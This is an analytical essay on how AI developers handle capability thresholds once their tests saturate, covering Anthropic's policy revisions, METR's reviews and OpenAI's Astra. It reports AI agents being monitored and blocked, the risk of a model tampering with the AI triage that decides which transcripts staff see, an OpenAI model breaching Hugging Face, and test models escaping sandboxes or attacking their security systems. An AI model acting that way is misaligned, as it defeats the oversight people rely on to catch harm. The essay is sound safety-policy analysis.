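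Aviation responded by requiring manufacturers to follow rules on how they develop, check and document software. The industry's software guidance, DO-178, sets no numerical limit on the probability of software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote the 1985 edition, which explains that none of the methods examined for estimating that probability was trusted enough to set a limit. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* still gives no guidance on methods of predicting software reliability, for nearly the same reason. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes its guidance as a supplement to the "engineering and operational judgment" behind any showing that an aircraft's systems comply.

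Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation asked for a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, certified the software by another method that was also insufficient. Good practice probably does lead to better software, but a developer who has followed every rule still can't say whether the software will fail once in a billion hours or once in a million.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that little had changed. People had even begun to cite their argument in defence of the rules it criticised, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate nobody can measure. Other engineers they respected thought that such probabilities only encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied that deciding which practices work best means asking which ones lead to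 fewer accidents, and that is a question about probabilities. They were especially worried that hardly anyone was collecting the evidence. For instance, nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

Safety engineers prefer to design the whole system so that its safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. Under draft guidance for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safety mechanism. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, which is a lot of testing but possible. An AI developer could take the same approach. It will never be able to show by testing that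 a model would attempt sabotage less than once in a billion tasks, but it can limit what the model is able to damage and test those limits separately.

If that isn't enough, Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less demanding requirement and treating it openly as a political decision about how much risk to accept. This lowers the standard, but everyone can see the change. Stretching the evidence until it seems to meet the old standard has the same effect on safety but hides the change.

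### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992. According to a 2009 account by the National Academies, the directors of three national laboratories must still tell the Secretary of Energy every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether testing needs to resume.

Since 2001 the laboratories have based much of this assessment on quantification of margins and uncertainties. Goodwin and Juzaitis, in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, present it as a common framework for the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. Analysts divide a weapon's operation into stages and identify what each stage must achieve for the next to succeed. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calls these conditions "gates". The margin is the difference between the expected performance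 and the minimum the gate requires. Analysts compare this margin with the uncertainty in their estimate.

Suppose a stage must deliver at least 100 units of energy and analysts expect 130 (the numbers are invented). The margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3, which is comfortable. If the materials age in ways nobody fully understands and the uncertainty grows to 25, the ratio falls to 1.2, and somebody should act before it reaches 1.

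This is another way of describing a guard band, but it shows two options that a pass mark can obscure. The laboratory can reduce the uncertainty with experiments and simulations, or it can increase the margin by changing the weapon, for example by replacing a part sooner. Similarly, the FAA's older guidance on aircraft systems lists safety margins among its design principles, to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions" that no analysis will have covered.

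An AI developer can act on the FAA's principle by making its safeguards stronger than its own estimates call for.

The nuclear method has had mixed reviews. In 2006, GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos agreed on the general idea but calculated and combined their uncertainties differently. A ratio of 3 at one laboratory might therefore not have meant the same as a ratio of 3 at the other. In 2009, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* called it a "sound and valuable framework" but noted that it doesn't replace the existing ways of assessing weapons.

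The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* also considers whether the method could support a planned new warhead without a return to testing. This is a harder case because the laboratories can check their calculations for existing weapons against more than 1,000 past explosions, but each change to a design makes those results a less reliable guide. The ratio also includes only the uncertainties that somebody has thought of.

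The policy has become less settled. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to restart, but a few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories were therefore still relying on margins, uncertainties and old test data going into 2026.

AI developers have no long record of full tests with known outcomes, and no agreed list of the stages between a model's abilities and a disaster. They can still write down the margin and the uncertainty separately, so that others can see which one they are relying on.

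### When a looser mark is right

Police use guard bands in the opposite direction. In another of OIML's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. A less accurate radar would raise the mark further, in the driver's favour.

A weaker measurement can justify a looser mark if the law is designed to avoid punishing innocent drivers, even when that means letting some speeding drivers go. In the AI example with an uncertainty of 8 points, the pass mark is 37% if the developer must show that the model is safe, and 63% if somebody else must show that it is dangerous. A developer that wants a looser mark because "the test hasn't shown any danger" is asking for somebody else to have to prove danger. It should have to argue for that directly,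 since most safety policies for dangerous abilities start by requiring the developer to show safety.

There are better reasons to loosen the mark. For example, the old one may have included a buffer that is no longer needed. If the developer replaces its 40 questions with 280 good ones, the uncertainty falls from 8 points to 3, and the mark can rise from 37% to 45% with the same protection. OIML shows that a more accurate instrument can reduce both the number of bad items that pass and the number of good ones that fail.

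But a buffer may have more than one purpose. For instance, Anthropic's policy once had a sixfold buffer on training scale to allow for a model's growth between rounds of testing. A more precise test would not justify removing that kind of buffer, though more frequent testing might.

The old test may also have measured the wrong thing. If a biology test mostly rewards textbook knowledge, a high score is weak evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon. The developer can check whether the mark stops harmless models by giving the test to older models that have been widely used without apparent harm, and to people who clearly lack the dangerous skill. If many of them reach the mark, it is probably too strict. It is harder to show that a looser mark still stops dangerous models, because there are few known dangerous models to test.

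Finally, waiting for a better test may do more harm than going ahead. A model that finds security holes could help hospitals fix them before criminals break in. Let Δp be the extra chance that the model is dangerous if the developer relies on the weaker test, H the harm that a dangerous model would do, and D the cost of the delay. Going ahead has the lower expected loss if

Δp × H < D

In the Bayes example, the weaker test adds about 3 percentage points of risk. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, the added expected harm is $30 million, so a delay that costs $50 million isn't worth it. If it would do $10 billion, the added expected harm is $300 million, so the developer should wait.

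D should include only what society loses through the delay. If customers buy a similar model from a competitor in the meantime, the developer loses sales but the public loses very little. H should include harm to everyone, including people who have never used the model, who may be most of those at risk. A company that counts all its own lost revenue and leaves out harm to strangers will nearly always conclude that it should go ahead.

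OIML notes that with a suitable economic model, the cheapest rule can be calculated directly. This works well for ball bearings, because the manufacturer has measured thousands of them and knows what a bad one costs, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and the delay costs $100 million. Going ahead is then better only if the added risk is below 1 in 10,000. If one expert guesses that the risk is 1 in a million and another guesses 1 in 1,000, the first guess favors going ahead and the second favors delay. The developer can't run thousands of trials of a catastrophe to find out who is right.

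The calculation may also contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini argue that doubts about an argument's assumptions should count as part of the uncertainty. If an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so making the analysis more precise would hardly change the total.

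Expected loss is also an average, which is most useful to someone who will make many similar decisions and can absorb the losses. A factory that ships a faulty bearing can refund the customer and adjust its limits. A large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate and no chance to make a better decision next time.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend at least working out how the conclusion changes as the uncertain figures vary, including in the worst case. For an AI developer, that would mean repeating the comparison with the most pessimistic estimate that a well-informed expert defends, and loosening the pass mark only if going ahead is still better than delaying. In the example, going ahead is worse, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes the expected harm ten times the loss from the delay.

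The developer might then do better to reduce the possible harm than to argue about its probability. If releasing the model only to vetted hospitals and security firms cut the worst case to $10 billion, the pessimist's expected harm would fall to $10 million. Even if the limited release avoided only half the cost of the delay, it would save $50 million, so both experts could agree to it.

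## How Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research when its tests ran out

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. Over the next nine months, it dropped the threshold based on that ability, wrote a new one about the speed of AI progress, clarified the new one, and then declared it met because of models it expected to build. By then, no test of a single model could have shown whether the threshold was met. Some of the changes made the rule stricter, some made it looser, and one or two did both.

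### A threshold that became hard to rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied to Opus 4.6, set two thresholds for automated research. The lower one was the junior-researcher threshold described earlier. A model crossed the upper one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which roughly means making AI models improve much faster than before. A model that crossed it needed, at a minimum, security that would stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights.

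Anthropic had planned to rule out both thresholds by showing that a model lacked an easier ability. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic didn't need to test whether it could do a researcher's job. This saves effort and errs on the safe side. But once a model can do the easier tasks, the company has to test for the job itself, and Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cutoffs on the company's tests for that.

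The policy made precautionary classification the default. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It nevertheless determined that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. It also published the sabotage risk report mentioned earlier, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5.

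It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule. Anthropic believed it had shown what it needed to show, so the default of treating the model as over the threshold never applied. A stricter reader could argue that the default was meant for cases like this, where the showing rests on subjective assessments. Besides the report that Anthropic wrote anyway, applying the default would mainly have added a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards as well. In February, Anthropic accepted weaker evidence for meeting the same written standard.

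Anthropic had faced a milder version of this problem before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its first policy with ones it thought better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days late. It then rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval relaxed the rule, since more can change between rounds, though better tests may have partly made up for this.

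### The survey of 16 staff

In the survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision, 16 respondents judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, their answers would have counted as unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

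Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic sent direct messages only to those five. It then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

This was wrong about one person. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in the spring, learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no usable answer. METR dropped the complaint from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

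Following up only on the worrying answers is a more serious problem than the miscount, because the corrections could make the model look less capable but never more capable. Some of the 11 who ticked "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior job, but nobody went back to them, so their answers stood. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives no sign that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided one-sided corrections by clarifying the question and putting it to all 16 again.

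The questionnaire's wording may also have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. Its introduction said it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both issues minor. It was more worried about whether people can judge such things, because its own randomised trials had made it doubt that software developers can tell how much AI affects their work.

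METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also showed METR some private material, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes, which METR thought helped but wasn't enough. METR still agreed with Anthropic about the risk because of outside evidence. It had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

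METR sent Anthropic the finished review on April 27, so most of the outside evidence came too late for the February decision, as with METR's review of the sabotage report. We can conclude from METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but not that the February procedure would have caught an unsafe model.

Most of METR's suggestions were easy to adopt. Anthropic could let survey respondents answer with any percentage, or at least add an option such as "<1% chance". It could also survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and report how long each respondent had used the model. METR also wanted Anthropic to track signs that might change earlier than staff opinion, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power and how much it spends on research. None of the changes to the survey would have delayed a release for long, so a developer that relies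 on expert judgement because its tests are saturated can at least collect that judgement carefully.

### A new threshold two weeks later

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, two weeks after the statement about subjective assessments. It replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers with one for AI that can fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic measures only AI research, and its working definition is a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

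The new threshold is looser for some models. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does, but didn't double the pace of progress, would have crossed the old lower threshold but doesn't cross the new one. This counts as a relaxation under this report's definition. The new threshold is much closer to the old upper one, but it replaces the word "dramatic" with a number.

Having a number is an improvement, since people could disagree indefinitely about what counts as dramatic. The new wording also covers a danger that the junior-researcher threshold could miss. If AI did all the coding and ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could become very fast even though no model had fully replaced a person. METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, the first under the new policy, for overlooking this possibility. The report's main evidence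 was still the staff survey about replacing junior researchers. That survey could help rule out full automation, but it provided little evidence about acceleration, which was now enough on its own to cross the threshold.

Anthropic still has to address the risks from a model pursuing its own goals, even though the old lower threshold is gone. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model can reach this threshold well before it could do a researcher's whole job, so the duty now applies earlier, but in return Anthropic promises less. It will describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to argue that its models won't commit such sabotage, but it gives no guarantee.

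Anthropic loosened its security requirement for a model that dramatically speeds up research. Version 2.2 of its policy required protection against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 lists comparable security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic itself plans to fund and complete ambitious security research projects, but it could do so and still be unable to keep out a determined state. The change is part of the same shift that ended Anthropic's commitment to pause.

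The default under uncertainty seems to have changed too. Before, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The working definition in version 3.0 triggers the threshold "at the point where we determine" that a model could double progress. Read literally, this keeps a model below the threshold as long as Anthropic is unsure. Anthropic softened this in its February Risk Report by acknowledging that it would need to make the reports more comprehensive if it became less confident about what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Still, the older kind of rule protects people much better when the tests have run out, because it applies until somebody can rule out danger.

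### What counts as doubled progress

Readers soon noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that researchers get twice as much done or that the models themselves improve twice as fast. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic specified the second meaning and wrote that this did not significantly change the policy.

The difference was large. AI progress also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish, so a researcher who writes code ten times as fast won't produce better models ten times as fast. By October, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those estimates were right, Anthropic would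 have crossed the threshold long before on the productivity reading. But they came from informal polls on Slack, and METR called them very weak evidence.

So version 3.1 was looser than one reading of version 3.0 and identical to the other. Anthropic says it had always meant the reading that matches version 3.1, which seems believable because the original sentence was about "AI progress" and didn't mention researchers.

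The wording had changed again by November 2026, when the policy was at version 3.4. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* paraphrases the threshold at that point as an overall rate of improvement about twice the rate expected without a large contribution from AI.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Compared with the version before |
|---|---|---|
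| 2.2, lower threshold (May 2025) | A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could make two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Looser for a model that replaces juniors without doubling progress; stricter for one that doubles progress without replacing anyone |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with progress meaning the models' overall abilities | Looser than the productivity reading, otherwise the same |
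| 3.4 (by November 2026) | Progress is about twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI | Depends on what else is affecting progress |

The difference in the last row can make the newer wording either looser or stricter, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20. Progress has doubled compared with the past. But if half of the increase came from hiring and better data, progress without AI would have been 15 points a year, so AI has sped it up by only a third, and the newer wording is looser. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, because the easy discoveries were used up, and that AI has kept it at 10. The older comparison would show no change, but AI has doubled the pace, so the newer wording is stricter.

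Comparing progress with what would have happened without AI more directly addresses the danger that Anthropic worries about, but the comparison is harder to make because nobody can observe that alternative.

### From August to November

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. An analyst plots the scores of the company's best models over time, fits one line to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the later scores, and divides the second slope by the first. A result of 2 means the scores are rising twice as fast as before.

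This method detects a change slowly. If the index normally rises 12 points a year and the pace doubles, after two months the newest model will be only 2 points above the old trend, a gap that chance could also produce in a single model's score. After a year the gap will be an obvious 12 points, but the company will have been past the threshold for that whole year. Anthropic can therefore no longer check the threshold by testing one model before release. It needs results from a series of models, and some of them may already be in use by the time the series is long enough.

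In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. It then invited METR to examine that claim, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR had access to the company from August 12 to October 29. It saw scores of unreleased models and records of computing use, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

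The published estimates of the speed-up rose while METR worked. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. On November 5, METR reported 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which someone could still argue from the released models alone. Outsiders checking Anthropic's claim in August would have lacked the models that mattered most.

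The interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the data couldn't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. A guard band would have helped. An interval that wide corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.3. By the method described earlier, a company that wanted 95% confidence of being below 2 would therefore have to act once its best estimate reached about 1.5. Anthropic's published estimate was already at that level in September.

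It was also unclear which figure to compare with the threshold of 2. METR thought that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but stressed that this was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If both central figures are right, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and about 0.18 of the increase had other causes. The pace without AI would then have been 1.18, and AI multiplied it by about 1.6, which is below the threshold under the newer wording. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 3, and the same calculation would then give about 2.1, which is above the threshold. This is rough arithmetic with public numbers, and dividing the credit between AI and other causes differently would change the results somewhat.

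METR had other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

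People who had read the same report disagreed about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and attributed the investigation to her colleagues, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR, though METR as a whole believed the rate of improvement had doubled. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

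Outsiders couldn't do much to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but the second would apply to nearly any good evidence about this threshold, so the public will probably have to rely on whoever gets to see the full version. McCandlish also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy.

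Even so, METR's investigation was a much better substitute for the missing test than the February survey. It used several kinds of evidence, including test scores, computing records and interviews. METR also accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its estimate came with a range, so readers could see that it didn't settle the matter.

### A threshold met by expectation

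At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. American companies must first file a registration statement that describes their business and its risks to investors. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on October 26 and amended it on November 2, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

The October filing showed how much Anthropic depended on crossing this threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company in this position has a strong interest in reaching the dangerous ability. It also has an interest in a definition that delays costly safeguards, and Anthropic writes the definition itself.

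In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, though it had not identified any current model as having done so. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again, and warned that its models could improve faster than it could develop and test safety measures for them.

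The first admission matters most for the threshold, because a company that knows it notices acceleration late should act before its measurements reach it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so eight days later, on November 10, when it amended the filing again and this time treated the threshold as met because of what it expected from future models.

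The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged in the system card, with some uncertainty, to be below the threshold. That judgement is compatible with the filing because it concerned whether a particular released model could double the pace of progress, while the filing concerned whether the company should start behaving as though it had such models, given what it expected to come.

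This decision was stricter than the policy required, since the requirement applied only once Anthropic had determined that a model could double progress. It nearly restored the default of version 2.2, under which the company treated a threshold as crossed if it couldn't rule that out. It went slightly further, because the old default applied to a model that existed and could be examined.

People outside the company can't check a determination based on expectation the way they could check a test result, and no later measurement clearly shows whether it was right. This matters less when a developer declares a threshold met, because a mistake then only leads to some unnecessary safeguards. If Anthropic ever declared a threshold unmet because it expected progress to slow, it should have to provide much more evidence.

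Anthropic also made the declaration while it was selling shares. A company that fails to warn investors about a serious risk can be sued, so it has a reason to disclose the risk early, but that reason weakens once the sale is over. Outsiders can't tell how much the lawyers influenced the decision and how much the safety staff did, which makes it harder to predict whether Anthropic would do the same next time.

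### What followed in practice

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes the security research mentioned above, logs of all critical activity in AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and stronger efforts by its own staff to break its safeguards. The company also has to publish the results in Risk Reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

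Some of this had begun months earlier. In April, Anthropic announced that it had launched the security projects. It also replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Later that month, in version 3.2, it made the rule on reviews stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. The Trust is meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's decisions. During METR's spring review, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication, but it neither did so nor removed anything.

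Anthropic was also already monitoring its AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. A second system reviewed work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

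So people looked at one flagged transcript in 2,000. This may be enough if the automatic reviews are good at ranking cases, but the company then depends on AI to decide which AI behaviour its staff see. A model with bad goals would have an obvious reason to interfere with that step. In version 3.0, Anthropic recognises that AI systems at this level of ability might manipulate the evidence people use to judge risk, and therefore recommends very high standards of proof.

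Anthropic published these figures in September along with a new measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. METR had asked in the spring for early signs of this kind, which can change before benchmark scores do. But the measure tracks who does the work rather than how fast the models improve, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without much effect on the pace of improvement if that work were all routine.

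Anthropic's most burdensome step was delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks. Since February, the policy's wording had allowed Anthropic to pause but no longer required it to, so the delay was voluntary. It was also modest relative to the speed that prompted the concern. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about eleven.

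## Whether AI developers should relax a threshold they cannot test

A developer that can't tell whether its model has crossed a capability threshold must choose whether to risk adding unnecessary filters and delays to a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one without them. Anthropic and OpenAI have usually preferred the first risk when deciding about a particular model. They have also loosened some rules that apply to all their models, partly because of competition.

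### Treating the model as over the line

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later called this kind of uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

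OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. The higher level, Critical, is for models that create a new kind of danger. As a precaution, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, High for biology in July 2025. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity.

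It makes sense for a developer to use safeguards when it can't run the test, because it can remove an unnecessary filter once a better test arrives but can't undo an attack. Developers can also underestimate their models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

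Precaution has drawbacks, though. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters block so much legitimate biology that biologists joke about them and competitors cite them to promote their own products. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would convince governments and other companies to act. When it acted as a precaution, it could say only that it hadn't ruled this out, which turned out to be a weak argument.

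A developer can also be cautious about one ability and not about another. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) before the company uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI admitted its measures for GPT-5.3-Codex might not appear to meet this standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also carry out long series of actions without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to test.

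The framework gives OpenAI some support, because its description of the risk mentions this kind of autonomy. But the list of required safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition, and two critics cited by Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, but in effect assumed that the model lacked an ability OpenAI couldn't measure.

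### When the next level's safeguards don't exist

OpenAI could safely treat a model as High because it knew what safeguards a High model needed. As of April 2025, it had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model, though it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

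On August 7, 2026, before the update, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Work that met the controls continued, so this was not a full halt. OpenAI could answer that the framework requires a halt only for a model that has definitely reached the Critical level. But then OpenAI applied only some of that level's requirements to a model it was treating as possibly Critical.

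Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test was saturated and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better than the previous model and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

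Experts also set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days because a few successful break-ins were enough to show that Astra had the ability. The precaution gave OpenAI time to replace a saturated test, and the result showed that the precaution was justified.

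The safeguards are harder to assess. OpenAI judged on September 1 that they reduced the risk enough for release and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts failures by about four-fifths. But if an attacker tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past the model. OpenAI is therefore relying heavily on its other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring.

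OpenAI also tested Astra on tasks where it could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

These are real improvements, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a score that would have counted as too low. It states that Critical safeguards must stop attackers from misusing the model and contain the model if it misbehaves. Without a pass mark set in advance, the company chose the evidence and then decided it was good enough.

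Anthropic expects a harder version of the same problem at its higher safety levels, which it has left largely undefined. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's strongest security level, meant to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that treats a model as over a threshold requiring this level of security has committed itself to stopping until that security exists.

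### Holding the model back or narrowing its release

OpenAI partly accepted this consequence in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if abilities seemed to be outpacing safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

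A narrow release keeps some of a model's benefits while the developer waits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic had earlier limited its Mythos-class models, which it had in February 2026, to a set of partners working on defence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

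Amodei writes that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead because of this, but that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because someone who finds a flaw first can usually fix it before others exploit it.

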